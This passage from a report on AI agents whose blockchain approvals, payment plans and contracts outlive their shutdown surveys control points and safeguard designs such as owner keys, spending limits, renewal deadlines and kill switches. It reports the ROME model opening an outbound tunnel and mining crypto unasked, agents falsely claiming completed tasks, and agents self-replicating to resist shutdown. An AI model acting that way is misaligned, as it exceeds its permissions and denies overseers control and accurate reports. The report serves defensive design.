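According to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, the court's reasoning would seem not to apply where a project's members keep some control of its services. A contract deployed by an agent could fall between contracts that someone controls and contracts that nobody controls. If the agent's address was the only administrator and its key is gone, the code still provides for an administrator but nobody can act as one. How a court would classify such a contract is untested.

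The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. As of 2026, the immutable contracts are still as usable as when their developers gave up control, and the legal pressure has shifted to the developers. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the two more serious charges. Convicting a developer may deter others, but it doesn't enable anyone to switch the contracts off.

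### Operators of second-layer networks

A second-layer network such as Base processes transactions on its own computers and records the results on Ethereum. On most of these networks, one company runs the sequencer, the computer that puts transactions in order. That company can refuse transactions from a particular address or stop the whole network.

In June 2024, after a thief took several million dollars from an exchange called Velocore, the operator of one such network, Linea, stopped producing blocks for about an hour and blocked the thief's addresses. The thief had already moved some of the money to Ethereum.

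Many second-layer networks let users bypass a sequencer that refuses their transaction by submitting it through Ethereum. The network then has to include it, typically within 12 to 24 hours. Ethereum's gas prices will deter a keeper that earns 50 cents per call from doing this, but not somebody who is owed 50,000 dollars.

Stopping the whole network only postponed its transactions, and it affected all its users. A weekly purchase that falls due during a halt goes through soon after the network restarts. During the halt, a borrower whose collateral is losing value can't add more. Only a permanent closure, such as that of Polygon zkEVM, ends a network's contracts for good.

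### When validators freeze or rewrite a chain

The validators of a blockchain can do more than anyone else if enough of them agree, because they can change the rules so that money moves without its owner's signature.

Ethereum's community did this once, in 2016, when miners did the job validators do now. The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract. On 17 June, an attacker exploited a flaw in its code and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. The fund's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing the money for several weeks, which gave the community time to debate a response. Developers first suggested that miners ignore transactions from the affected contracts, but dropped the idea because attackers could have used it to clog the network.

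On 20 July most of the network switched to software that moved the fund's ether to a new contract, from which investors could reclaim it. The change reversed no one else's transactions, although people often call it a rollback. Marino and Juels list it as evidence that blockchains are less irreversible than their reputation suggests. A minority rejected the change and continued the old chain as Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker kept the money.

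Ethereum has refused such help since. In November 2017 a user accidentally destroyed a shared piece of code, which locked about 514,000 ether in hundreds of other people's wallets. The owners were known and there was no thief, so the case was closer to a lost key than The DAO had been. A 2018 proposal to restore the code met strong opposition, and Ethereum never adopted it.

Smaller networks have been quicker to act. In October 2022 an attacker created 2 million BNB, worth over 500 million dollars, by exploiting a bridge to BNB Smart Chain. The chain had only a few dozen active validators, and they halted it for several hours. This trapped most of the money but also held up everyone else's transactions.

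The validators of the Sui blockchain used a more selective method in 2025. On 22 May an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, the largest exchange on Sui, and moved about $60 million of it to Ethereum. Within hours, validators began to ignore transactions from the attacker's addresses, which froze about $162 million on Sui while other users could carry on as normal. A transaction on Sui needs the approval of validators with more than two-thirds of the staked currency, so validators with a third can block it.

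That froze the money but did not return it. Validators and the people who had staked currency with them then voted, with more than 90 per cent of the stake in favour, to change the network's software so that a specified recovery transaction could take the money from the attacker's addresses as if the attacker had signed it. The funds went to a wallet with several trusted keyholders. The vote ended a week after the theft.

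The intervention helped Cetus's customers, but it also showed that Sui's validators could block any address and spend its money, which worried people who use blockchains to avoid that. An operator with a stuck contract might want the same help, but the sum frozen on Sui was more than 50,000 times the 3,000 dollars in the opening example, and validators are unlikely to change their software for so little.

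| Who can act | What they can block | How quickly | Cost to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin issuer | Transfers of its own token from a chosen address | Minutes after deciding, which may take a court order | Everyone with money at the same address |
| Exchange | Orders on its books and withdrawals from its accounts | Once it identifies the order or deposit | Customers who received the money innocently |
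| Keeper company | Its own calls | At once for one job, if its system allows | Every customer, if the service closes |
| Price-feed provider | Actions that need a current price | By the next update | Every contract using the feed |
| Website owner | Visitors who can't call the contract directly | Usually within a day | The site's legitimate users |
| Model or hosting provider | The agent process | Minutes after deciding | Few people, though a sealed key may be lost |
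| Operator of a second-layer network | Transactions from a chosen address, often only for a day | Minutes to hours | Everyone on the network, if it halts |
| Some builders or validators | Very little; they mostly cause delay | At once | Little |
| Enough validators together | Any transaction, and they can move money without its key | Hours on some small chains, weeks on Ethereum in 2016 | Everyone who relies on the chain's rules, and possibly a split |

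### Can anybody stop these contracts?

Marino and Juels argue that there may be no practical way to stop a harmful contract even after someone has identified it. Hu and Fangting go further, describing blockchains as infrastructure designed so that nobody can shut an agent down. But both papers include points of control, and Hu and Fangting expect people to rely on what they call quarantine rather than culling.

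Both papers are right about the code. Nobody removed Forsage or Tornado Cash, and Ethereum had to split to undo The DAO hack. But a shutdown only has to keep the agent's arrangements from taking effect, and many of those depend on a company. An x402 payment in USDC, for example, uses a token that Circle can freeze. Whether the company will act is harder to predict, because the precedents with fast results all involved millions of dollars or the US government.

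The table assumes that nobody has the agent's key and that the validators don't intervene.

| Scheduled action or permission | Could an outsider stop it? |
|---|---|
| Payment in USDC from a contract that holds only the agent's money | Yes, Circle could freeze the contract |
| The same payment from a contract with many customers | Yes, but Circle would freeze everyone's money |
| Payment in ether from a contract that anyone may call | No |
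| Payment in ether from a contract that only one keeper company may call | Yes, the company could stop calling |
| Approval that covers USDC or USDT in the agent's wallet | Yes, the issuer could freeze the wallet |
| Approval that covers DAI or most joke tokens | No |
| Sale of ether for USDC, delivered to the agent's wallet | Yes, Circle could freeze the wallet |
| Scheme that takes money from the public | Only partly, by removing its website and warning people |

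In the opening example, the operator switched off the server on a Thursday, and the next purchase was due on Monday. If the stablecoin was USDC, the operator should contact Circle that Thursday with the contract's address, proof of who funded it and evidence that no other customer has money there. A weekend leaves little time to obtain a freeze, so the operator should expect to lose the first 1,000 dollars but may save the other 2,000. If the agent had converted everything to ether before paying it into the contract, there would be no issuer to ask for a freeze.

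## How likely agents are to leave actions running

Nobody knows how often a stopped agent leaves behind on-chain actions that can still take effect. Any estimate must rely on arguments about what could happen, a few incidents, and tests of what AI models can do.

### How harm could outlast the agent

Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that an AI agent could create something harmful that nobody can remove, and that the harm could continue after the agent is inactive. Their reasons are that blockchains resist outside control, that agents can hold crypto and deploy smart contracts, and that agents make mistakes, serve criminals or pursue goals nobody intended.

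In Marino and Juels's invented running example, an operator tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit, and the agent deploys a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. They use the example to explain three categories of harm, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity.

Autonomy here means that an agent can act on a blockchain without anyone being able to stop it. In the example, nobody can delete the contract. The agent can collect the proceeds and spend them on further harm while it is running, and the contract may still attract new victims after the agent becomes inactive.

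Anonymity here means that investigators may be unable to connect the contract with the agent that deployed it. If so, they can't find the agent to shut it down or tell how many other agents are running similar schemes. This is mostly a problem for outsiders, since an operator knows which agent to stop, though perhaps not every address it used.

Automaticity means that contracts pay out by themselves, so strangers can work for an agent without having to trust it. Marino and Juels give the example of an agent that bets on politicians' deaths and then posts a contract with a bounty for killing them. They suggest people could still try to collect the bounty long after somebody has shut the agent down.

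### Replies to the argument

One of the main objections Marino and Juels list is that blockchains are easier to control than they look. Besides the controls at exchanges and stablecoin issuers, the public ledger helps investigators trace payments, and some contracts are written so that they can be halted. Marino and Juels accept that these means of control make the harms milder, and many of their proposed remedies rely on them. The same controls help less with a scheme like Forsage, which left no pool of money to freeze.

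Another objection is that people exaggerate the risk of AI errors and misalignment, or that better training will deal with it. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues something other than what people intended. Sometimes its developers specified the goal badly. For example, an agent told to maximise reposts on X may learn that abuse gets the most attention. Sometimes the system picks up other goals during training. Marino and Juels expect acquiring money to be a common one, because money helps with almost any task.

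Better training would make the pyramid scheme less likely. It would do much less to stop agents from leaving ordinary scheduled actions running, because that can happen when an agent does exactly what its operator asked, as in the opening example.

Several companies sell tools that let agents deploy contracts, and Marino and Juels say that an agent without such tools could in theory write its own. They argue that agents can operate on a larger scale than people, are prone to error and misalignment, and may develop dangerous abilities that nobody expected. This is their answer to the objection that an agent's pyramid scheme is a familiar blockchain harm with an AI in place of a person. An operator may also learn of an agent's contract only by searching for it, whereas people who deploy a contract themselves generally know they have done so.

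### Is the problem the agent or its contracts?

Allen and colleagues seem to take the opposite view, writing that a wallet doesn't make an AI system harder to shut down. Their August 2026 survey comes from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group with members at Cornell Tech and other universities. Juels co-edited the survey, so a direct contradiction would be surprising.

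Most of the apparent disagreement comes from different uses of the word "agent". Allen and colleagues' reassurance is about the agent process, while Marino and Juels also worry about the contracts that remain after that process ends, so an operator can accept both positions.

Allen and colleagues also warn of "unstoppable autonomous agents", which somebody might deploy on purpose or which might escape from a restricted environment and copy themselves. Such an agent would be hard to stop because it would run on machines that no single person or company controlled. They consider how to detect one and shut it down an open research question.

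| Question | Marino and Juels | Allen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Can somebody shut down an ordinary agent's process? | Yes, if they can identify the agent | Yes, by turning off its server |
| Could an agent on a decentralised network resist shutdown? | Yes | Yes, though current models can't yet spread to outside machines unaided |
| Can contracts continue after the agent stops? | Yes, and they may go on harming people | Yes, contracts resist shutdown |
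| Does a wallet make an agent more dangerous? | Yes, access to crypto is a dangerous capability in itself | It automates payments but makes the agent neither more intelligent nor harder to stop |

They do disagree about the last question. Marino and Juels reason that crypto buys goods and services, including computing power, so an agent that can get crypto can get most other resources too. *Self-Sovereign Agent* supports them, noting that nobody can disable a wallet through the blockchain's own rules, that agents have trouble using banks because they have no legal identity, and that some services already sell access to AI models for crypto. An agent with a wallet might therefore keep paying its bills after its operator has stopped paying them.

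Allen and colleagues are still right about the typical agent, because its operator can turn off the server no matter how much money is in the wallet. Their reassurance is weaker for an agent that can rent its own server.

Other findings in the IC3 survey suggest that leftovers will become more common. Allen and colleagues expect AI to write most smart contracts eventually, often from vague instructions, such as a request to make money from an existing contract. The agent then has to decide what to aim for and which limits to respect. They also note that different AI models tend to fail in similar ways. If a popular model tends to leave approvals open, thousands of agents could do the same.

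They doubt that reputation systems can prevent such harm, because an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done damage. On an ordinary platform, the company in charge could suspend the agent or reverse a fraudulent payment, but a decentralised network has no such company.

### Lobstar Wilde

The clearest incident so far was an error in February 2026, when an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away joke tokens worth several hundred thousand dollars on paper. Its owner, Nik Pash, gives the most detailed account in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash.

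Pash had given the agent an account on X and a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. Strangers then created a token called LOBSTAR, gave the agent 5 per cent of the supply and arranged for it to receive a fee from every trade. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sent it to people who begged for money on X.

One night the agent crashed because a tool name in its conversation exceeded a 200-character limit, and the AI model's provider rejected every further request. When Pash checked the next morning, the agent had done nothing for over six hours. He started a new session, which cleared the agent's working memory, and told it to catch up by reading its old messages. It relearned from them to give tokens to people who begged, but not that its wallet already held a large gift of LOBSTAR.

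Someone then asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 of LOBSTAR and checked its balance only afterwards. It mistook all 52 million tokens in the wallet for the ones it had just bought, and sent them all.

Other accounts differ on most of the figures. Marino and Juels write that the agent meant to send $100 worth of SOL, and that the price of SOL then rose by 32 per cent. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) says that it was LOBSTAR's price that rose, which is much more plausible because a joke token's price moves far more easily than a major currency's. Whale Alert values the gift at about $441,788, while the crypto news site ForkLog values it at about $250,000. ForkLog also mentions a post in which the agent claimed it had meant to send $4.

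Explanations for the transfer also differ. Observers cited by Whale Alert suspected a misplaced decimal or a fault in the interface, while OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) attributes the transfer to a misunderstood request. Pash's explanation is the most credible because he had access to the agent's records and acknowledges his own oversight. His figure of $450,000 is less reliable as a measure of the loss. According to Whale Alert, the recipient sold part of the tokens for only about $40,000. Attention from the mistake also brought in enough trading fees that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day.

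The transfer was complete as soon as the network processed it, so there was nothing left to cancel. But an agent that can lose track of the largest holding in its own wallet could easily forget an action it has left running, such as a purchase plan or a token approval. Pash's agent had never written the balance to a file, because it had only come across the figure while working. An approval that an agent grants in the middle of another task could go unrecorded for the same reason.

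In *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study of live AI agents, several agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system showed they had not. This is another reason to build the inventory from signing records rather than from the agent's reports.

### Misuse

An attacker who takes control of an agent usually wants its money at once, as in the AIXBT theft, and an immediate transfer leaves nothing running. But an attacker who can make the agent sign a payment may also be able to make it sign a token approval, which would stay valid after the agent's process ends. After a break-in, the operator should check for new approvals as well as missing money.

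A criminal could also deploy a contract that is meant to work without its creator. Allen and colleagues describe a "rogue smart contract" that pays a reward for a crime. In their example, the crime is vandalising the Washington Monument with a giant red balloon. The vandal records the detail of the balloon on the blockchain beforehand in concealed form and reveals it afterwards. The contract then uses an AI model to check whether news reports mention a red balloon, and pays if they do.

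Such a contract could pay out long after the agent that deployed it had stopped, but it would still need an oracle to put the question to the AI model. Allen and colleagues suggest that oracles should refuse requests that appear to serve a crime, and should judge this from the contract's code, since a question about a balloon seems harmless by itself. They acknowledge that somebody might set up an oracle without these safeguards. They treat rogue contracts as a future risk and report no case of an agent deploying one.

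### Crypto mining at Alibaba

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, reports that an AI agent turned to crypto without being instructed to. The researchers had trained ROME, an AI model for programming and other multi-step tasks. Part of the training used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and the training reinforces whatever earns a reward.

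Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and signs of cryptocurrency mining (using computing power to earn newly issued coins). The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals, at times when the model was using tools and running code. According to its logs, the model had started those steps itself.

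In the most serious instance, the model opened a connection from an Alibaba server to an outside address, and somebody could have used that connection to bypass the firewall. It also diverted graphics processors from training to mining. Neither action was requested in its tasks or needed to complete them.

Marino and Juels write that the agent opened the tunnels in order to mine. *Let It Flow* reports both the connection and the mining but does not link them. It does not identify the currency, the amount mined or the address that would have received the coins. The account also relies on the team's interpretation of its own logs. Even so, the alerts matched the model's activity, which is good evidence that the behaviour came from the model.

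The episode supports the idea that agents can do harmful things nobody asked for. It is much weaker evidence that they leave things running, because the researchers mention no wallet, contract or scheduled transaction. Mining stops when somebody turns off the machine doing it, although any coins earned stay at the address that received them.

The researchers responded by creating training examples of safe behaviour, partly to teach agents never to take an irreversible step without explicit permission. A model that reliably followed this rule would have to ask before sending almost any blockchain transaction.

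### What tests show

Whether agents leave actions running also depends on what they are able to set up. Operating a wallet is no longer very hard for them. In 2023, evaluators tested whether AI models could set up a Bitcoin wallet, because an agent that copies itself would need to pay for computing power. Today companies supply the wallet, and Lobstar Wilde used one to trade tokens and to pay people $500 each for completing odd tasks. Some agents can also deploy contracts, as Spore.fun's agents showed by issuing their own tokens.

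Researchers have tested more thoroughly whether models can find flaws in smart contracts. Allen and colleagues cite a test in which AI agents devised attacks that would have taken more than $4.6 million from a set of these contracts. The agents used general-purpose models with adjusted instructions but no special training for the task.

Two other benchmarks, BountyBench and EVMBench, include separate tasks for detecting, repairing and exploiting flaws. According to Allen and colleagues, models in BountyBench were better at repairing flaws than at exploiting them, while those in EVMBench were better at exploiting them. In EVMBench, newer models did better on all three tasks. So it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will benefit more, but both are likely to become more capable.

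Old approvals and contracts become riskier over time, because they stay the same after the agent stops while the tools for attacking them improve. An operator can use the same models to check an abandoned contract, but Allen and colleagues point out that this kind of analysis can find flaws in a contract but cannot prove that it is secure.

Models are less capable of acquiring computing power by themselves. In tests that Allen and colleagues cite, models managed many of the separate steps, such as starting a rented cloud server, but could not complete the whole process. Identity checks were a particular obstacle. Recent studies also suggest that some agents can copy themselves, which could help them resist shutdown, though an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considers ordinary hacking and stolen passwords more urgent.

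None of these tests measures how often agents cancel their plans and approvals when a job ends. That would be the most useful figure for an operator, and it should be fairly easy to obtain. Researchers could give agents a trading task on a test network, tell them to finish, and count the plans and approvals still open.

### Which leftovers to expect

Without such a test, the likelihood of each type of leftover is a matter of judgement. The table starts with the most likely.

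| Leftover | What has to happen first | How likely |
|---|---|---|
| Token approval | The agent trades on an exchange that asks for one | Very likely for an agent that trades on-chain |
| Recurring purchase, payment stream or open order | The operator asks for it, or the agent chooses it as a way to do its job | Likely for agents that manage money over weeks or months |
| Arrangement missing from the agent's own records | A crash or restart clears the agent's memory | Plausible, given what happened to Lobstar Wilde |
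| Permission obtained by an attacker | Somebody tricks the agent or gets into its controls | Plausible, since attackers have already targeted agents with wallets |
| Harmful contract that nobody asked for | The agent goes beyond its instructions and deploys it | Possible, but neither Lobstar Wilde nor ROME did this |

The cases in the first two rows can arise without any error, crime or misaligned goal, so an operator should expect to find something to cancel even if the agent has always behaved well. The pyramid scheme, which belongs in the last row, would do far more harm than a forgotten approval, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

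### Has it already happened?

Marino and Juels give no example of an action that an AI agent had scheduled taking effect after someone stopped the agent, and neither do Allen and colleagues in their discussion of unstoppable agents. The incidents involving Lobstar Wilde, AIXBT and ROME don't qualify, because the agents aren't known to have left actions that took effect later.

Lobstar Wilde's crash is the closest case to an agent leaving actions running after being shut down. The agent could do nothing for more than six hours, but any LOBSTAR trades during that time would still have paid fees into its wallet. But strangers, not the agent, had set up the fees, and nobody had tried to shut it down.

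Such a case is almost certainly possible. The BarnBridge theft relied on approvals that people had granted years earlier, and it would have worked the same way if AI agents had granted them.

The absence of a known case is less reassuring because people are unlikely to notice or report one. The operator in the opening example would probably see the ether arrive on Monday but would have little reason to tell anyone. Victims of an abandoned pyramid scheme would know that they had lost money, but not that an agent had deployed the contract. An unused approval causes no loss until somebody exploits it, and the loss then looks like any other theft.

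Marino and Juels propose that researchers look for patterns that would distinguish agents' transactions from people's.

The known incidents came to light for reasons that wouldn't apply to most actions that agents leave running. Lobstar Wilde had thousands of followers and posted about its own mistake. ROME set off a company firewall. A small trading bot has no such audience, and a contract already on a blockchain sends no traffic through its operator's network.

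To document a case of an action taking effect after its agent stopped, someone would need to know when the agent's process ended and show that the agent, not a person with the same key, set up the action. The blockchain records when the action took effect, but usually only the operator or the hosting company knows the rest. Spore.fun would be a good place to start, because researchers have already studied its agents' blockchain records and 13 of the agents had stopped by May 2025. They could check whether anything those agents set up took effect afterwards.

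## Designing wallets and contracts that stop with the agent

Even an agent that follows its instructions will often leave approvals and purchase plans behind, so the best time to prepare for a shutdown is before the agent gets a wallet. The operator has to decide who can sign, how much the agent may spend, when its permissions expire and who can switch off the contracts it uses. Each safeguard has a drawback, usually gas fees, delay or extra work for somebody.

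### An agent key that the owner can replace

In the opening example, the contract accepted a cancellation only from the agent's address, and only one key could sign for that address. A smart-contract account avoids this problem because its owner can change which key can sign for it.

The owner of a TON agentic wallet can replace the agent's key or withdraw the money. To set up the wallet, the agent generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The owner then deploys the wallet contract from their own wallet, supplying the agent's public key and their own address. The contract activates only if it was deployed from that address, so nobody else can set up a working wallet in the owner's name.

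Replacing the agent's key with the owner's should also let the owner cancel the purchase plan, because the wallet keeps the address from which the plan accepts cancellations. Setting the agent's key to zero stops the agent just as well, but the owner may then have to install another key before cancelling anything in an outside contract.

TON gives every agent its own wallet and balance, which makes the inventory easier because the owner's other transactions aren't mixed in with the agent's. The agent can spend everything in that wallet, so the deposit is the only limit. An operator who wants to invest $4,000 over a month could deposit $1,000 a week, but would have to remember four deposits.

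The drawback of this design is that the operator must not lose the owner's key. The key should never be on the agent's server, and a second owner or an offline backup is worth setting up.

Alchemy describes the general idea as separating custody (who has the private key), authorisation (what the agent may do) and control (who can approve its actions or shut it off). In Alchemy's product for coding agents, a wallet company, Privy by default, has the private key. The agent's machine has only a separate key that identifies the agent. Before a request reaches Privy for signing, Alchemy checks it against the session the owner approved.

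Crossmint instead writes the limits into the wallet contract, which makes them harder for a compromised agent to bypass but slower to change. Alchemy recommends on-chain limits only as a backup to a check before signing. Alchemy sells such checks, but the advice is sound because the on-chain limits still hold if an attacker takes over the company's server.

The operator can also require a person's signature for some transactions. Marino and Juels suggest research into wallets that need a signature from a human or a more trusted agent, and into how agents might deceive people into approving requests without proper scrutiny. Someone who gets a hundred requests a day will probably stop reading them, so it makes sense to ask rarely. For example, the agent could pay up to $100 on its own but need a person's signature for larger payments, new approvals and new contracts.

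### What a spending limit doesn't cover

How much an agent can spend under a wallet's spending limit depends on whether the limit applies to each payment or each session. An agent limited to $100 per payment can still spend $5,000 in 50 payments. If the limit is $100 per session and the operator opens a new session every day, the agent can spend $3,000 in a month. Coinbase's agent wallets have both kinds of limit, and the agent can't change either.

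A limit may also cover only one token, so a limit on SOL would not have stopped Lobstar Wilde from giving away its LOBSTAR. It is safer to list the tokens an agent may move and block all others.

Several arrangements can get around a limit altogether:

- Money that the agent has paid into a contract counts once, when it leaves the wallet. The limit has no effect on what the contract does with it later.
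- A token approval moves no money, so a simple limit on transfers ignores it. Alchemy's session keys count approvals as well as transfers towards a token's cap.
- A signed permit or order may not count either, because somebody else submits it later.
- Admin commands, such as restarting a paused vault or handing over its admin role, cost only gas.

A list of permitted actions does not limit how much an agent can spend. Alchemy's sessions for coding agents specify whether the agent may send transactions or sign messages, but they cap the amount only for x402 payments. An optional permission lets the agent sign "typed data", the format used for token permits and many orders. An agent with that permission can leave behind signed permits and orders that no block explorer shows, so the operator should grant it only if the job requires it. Alchemy points out that sponsoring an agent's gas does not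 limit the agent either, because sponsorship only determines who pays the fees.

The operator can close most of these gaps by listing the contracts and functions the agent may call. If the agent may call only the swap function of one exchange, it can't deploy contracts or use admin commands, but it also can't use a better exchange until the owner adds that exchange to the list.

If the agent's job includes deploying contracts, the operator can restrict it to a single factory whose contracts all have an off switch and name the owner as administrator. The agent then can't deploy code it wrote itself, but the operator knows how to stop everything it deploys.

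### Permissions that expire

An expiry date ends a permission even if everyone has forgotten the agent. Alchemy attaches one to every session-key permission. But an approval the agent granted with the key can outlast the key, so the operator should also set an end date on every order, Permit2 approval and purchase plan.

Ordinary token approvals don't expire, but an agent can approve only the exact amount needed for each trade, so no allowance remains once the trade is complete. If each approval costs $1 in gas on Ethereum, an agent that trades once a day will pay about $365 a year for approvals. On chains with low gas fees, the cost is negligible, so there is little reason to grant unlimited approvals.

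A fixed expiry date is awkward for an agent that is supposed to run for years. If the date is close, useful work stops. If it is far off, a leftover can run for years. A renewable permission, sometimes called a dead man's switch, avoids this choice by ending unless somebody keeps extending it. It works as follows:

1. The operator deploys a contract that stores the owner's address, the address of a renewer and a renewal period, here seven days.
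2. The renewer calls the contract's renewal function, and the contract sets its deadline to seven days from that moment.
3. Whenever anyone asks the contract to act, it compares the current time with the deadline. If the deadline has passed, the transaction fails.
4. After the deadline, the contract accepts only a new renewal or a withdrawal to the owner's address.

The contract has to count the seven days from the latest renewal. If it added them to the old deadline instead, somebody could renew 52 times in one morning and keep the permission valid for a year.

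The agent should not renew its own permission, because a forgotten second copy of the agent could then keep the permission from expiring. A person or a separate program that monitors the agent can renew it instead. The renewal key doesn't need to be able to spend, so a thief who steals it can extend the permission but can't take the money. The owner should be able to cancel the permission at any time.

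### A seven-day renewal in numbers

Suppose a person renews the seven-day permission on Monday at 09:00 and the agent process ends a minute later. The contract can still act until 09:00 the following Monday, just under seven days after the agent stopped. If a monitoring program handles renewals and takes up to a day to detect that the agent has stopped, it may renew the permission once more in that time. The contract can then act for up to eight days after the agent stops, which is the renewal period plus the detection time. If a person keeps renewing out of habit, the contract can keep acting indefinitely.

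The table shows how the length of the period affects a plan that buys $1,000 of ether a week, if renewals stop when the agent does and each one uses 50,000 units of gas. At 10 billionths of an ether per unit of gas and $3,000 per ether, each renewal costs $1.50.

| Renewal period | Longest an action can outlive the agent | Most the plan can still spend | Renewals a year | Gas a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
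| 1 day | 1 day | $1,000 | 365 | $548 |
| 7 days | 7 days | $1,000 | 52 | $78 |
| 30 days | 30 days | $5,000 | About 12 | About $18 |

The one-day and seven-day periods have the same maximum, but with the one-day period the plan reaches it only if the agent stops within a day of the next purchase. Renewing a seven-day permission every five days costs about $110 a year and leaves two days to spare if the renewer is ill or the network is busy.

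A missed renewal also stops the arrangements of an agent that is working properly. If the renewer is on holiday when the deadline passes, Monday's purchase fails. If they return on Wednesday and the price of ether has risen by 4 per cent, the same amount of ether costs $1,040 instead of $1,000. That loss is minor, and if the price had fallen, the delay would have saved money.

A lapsed permission can do more harm to a loan, because it can block a job that adds collateral and so lead to liquidation, just as cancelling the job would. The operator can prevent this by letting the contract use a small reserve to add collateral or repay debt without a renewal. After the agent has stopped, the contract can spend no more than that reserve under this exception.

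A renewal deadline works only where the code checks it. An agent's account can be coded to send nothing after the deadline, but an exchange with an old token approval can still take the tokens through the token's own contract, which runs without calling the account. Approvals therefore still need to be limited to the exact amount needed.

### Ways to switch a contract off

Proposals for stopping smart contracts are older than today's AI agents. In *Setting Standards for Altering and Undoing Smart Contracts*, Marino and Juels (2016) observed that legally ending an agreement doesn't stop the code from carrying it out. They set four conditions for a contract that one party has the right to terminate. Termination must halt all automatic performance, only the party with that right may trigger it, the code must compensate for work already done, and any agreed terms, such as a termination fee, must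 be met first. They also described versions that need the consent of all parties or an order sent from a court's address.

Marino and Juels offered two ways to build this on Ethereum. One was the self-destruct instruction, which at the time deleted the contract's code and sent its ether to a chosen address. The other was a switch that lets an authorised party permanently move the contract from its normal state to an "undone" state, in which none of its other functions will run.

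For contracts that people want to change rather than end, they proposed putting individual functions in separate "satellite" contracts. The main contract stores the satellites' addresses, so people can replace a function by changing the stored address.

The attack on The DAO in June 2016 was a test case for these ideas. In Hacking Distributed's *Smart Contract Escape Hatches* (2016), Marino pointed out that the attacker had to call the faulty function repeatedly, so a switch to disable it could have stopped the theft soon after people noticed. Replacing the function would have been better, because the fund could have continued. He also suggested holding payouts in escrow for a while, so that a cancellation could return the money to investors.

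Ethereum has since made the self-destruct method nearly useless for this purpose. *EIP-6780, selfdestruct, we won't miss you* (rya-sge, 2024) explains that the change came with the Dencun upgrade of March 2024. According to Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *EIP-6780*, the instruction now sends out the contract's ether but leaves its code and stored data in place, unless it runs in the same transaction that created the contract. Ethereum made the change because a planned new way of storing accounts would scatter each account's data too widely for the network to find and delete all of it.

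This can mislead someone who relies on older documentation. The purchase plan in the opening example holds a stablecoin, so a self-destruct command would not move that money, and the remaining purchases would go ahead. The one-way switch still works because it changes only the contract's stored data.

Most current designs use one of three mechanisms, including a pause function and a permanent off switch. A pause function suits the first minutes of an emergency because somebody can lift the pause later. A permanent off switch prevents anyone from restarting the contract, so it suits the end of a shutdown, but using it by mistake can be expensive.

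An upgradeable contract resembles the 2016 satellites. Users call a proxy, a contract at a fixed address that runs code stored in another contract, and an administrator can change which contract supplies the code. This lets the administrator fix problems that nobody foresaw. It is also the most dangerous of the three designs, because the administrator could install code that takes everyone's money.

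A contract that an agent uses can reasonably combine a pause that several people can trigger with a permanent off switch that only the owner can use. Upgrades should be impossible or subject to a delay. The owner must be able to withdraw in every state, or stopping the contract will trap the money in it.

### Stolen emergency keys and broken promises

An emergency key gives thieves another target. The attackers who took over Bitmor's admin wallet and BarnBridge's governance used this kind of power to reach other people's money. The key's legitimate holders can abuse it too. According to Forkast, critics of a proposal for reversible Ethereum transactions warned that the panel deciding on reversals could collude.

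These cases are a good argument against all-powerful admin keys, but a weaker one against keys that can only stop a contract. Someone who steals a pause key can interrupt the contract and perhaps demand a ransom, but can't withdraw the money. If the permanent switch sends funds only to an address fixed in advance, the thief can't redirect them either. Requiring two of three people to sign makes theft harder, but is slower in an emergency. One person could therefore be enough to pause the contract, with two needed to unpause it.

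The other objection is that people may rely on a contract because nobody can change it. Suppose an agent hires a translator and puts $500 in a contract that pays on delivery. If the operator can cancel and take back everything, the translator has no more security than an ordinary promise would give. Under the 2016 standard of compensating completed work, a translator who had done two-fifths of the job would get $200, and the operator would get back $300.

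The difficulty is deciding how much work has been done. In Marino and Juels' sample code, the worker must propose a figure and the other party must approve it before the contract can be terminated. A worker who never proposes a figure could block the shutdown. It would be better to stop all new work immediately and leave only the disputed money in the contract until the parties or an arbitrator settle the amount.

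Marino also answered the complaint that such controls undermine decentralisation. He noted that The DAO already had human curators, and that asking Ethereum's founders to split the network was also a centralised decision. That is a fair reply for The DAO, but some Tornado Cash users presumably valued that nobody could intervene. The objection is weakest for a contract that manages only the operator's own money. No outsider depends on such a contract, so the operator has little reason to give up the power to cancel.

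Marino and Juels now call for research into kill switches for contracts that agents deploy. They want these controls applied carefully to agents, since blockchain users are unlikely to accept them for everyone. In 2016 Marino went further and suggested that Ethereum's maintainers consider adding a network-wide way to delete harmful contracts or requiring cancellation code in every contract. Ethereum has adopted neither, so whoever writes a contract decides whether to include a kill switch.

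### The opening example, redesigned

The table applies some of these designs to the original plan, which has $3,000 left when the operator switches off the server on Thursday. It assumes that the agent's key is lost and that outside callers trigger every purchase they can.

| Design | Spent after Thursday if nobody acts | Spent if the owner acts by Sunday | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's address can cancel | $3,000 | $3,000 | Depends on one key |
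| The agent can pay in only $1,000 a week | Nothing | Nothing | A crash also stops the purchases |
| A separate owner can cancel | $3,000 | Nothing | Somebody has to notice in time |
| Seven-day renewal, last renewed on Wednesday, and the owner can cancel | $1,000 | Nothing | Somebody has to renew every week |
| A person approves each purchase | Nothing | Nothing | Somebody has to be available every Monday |

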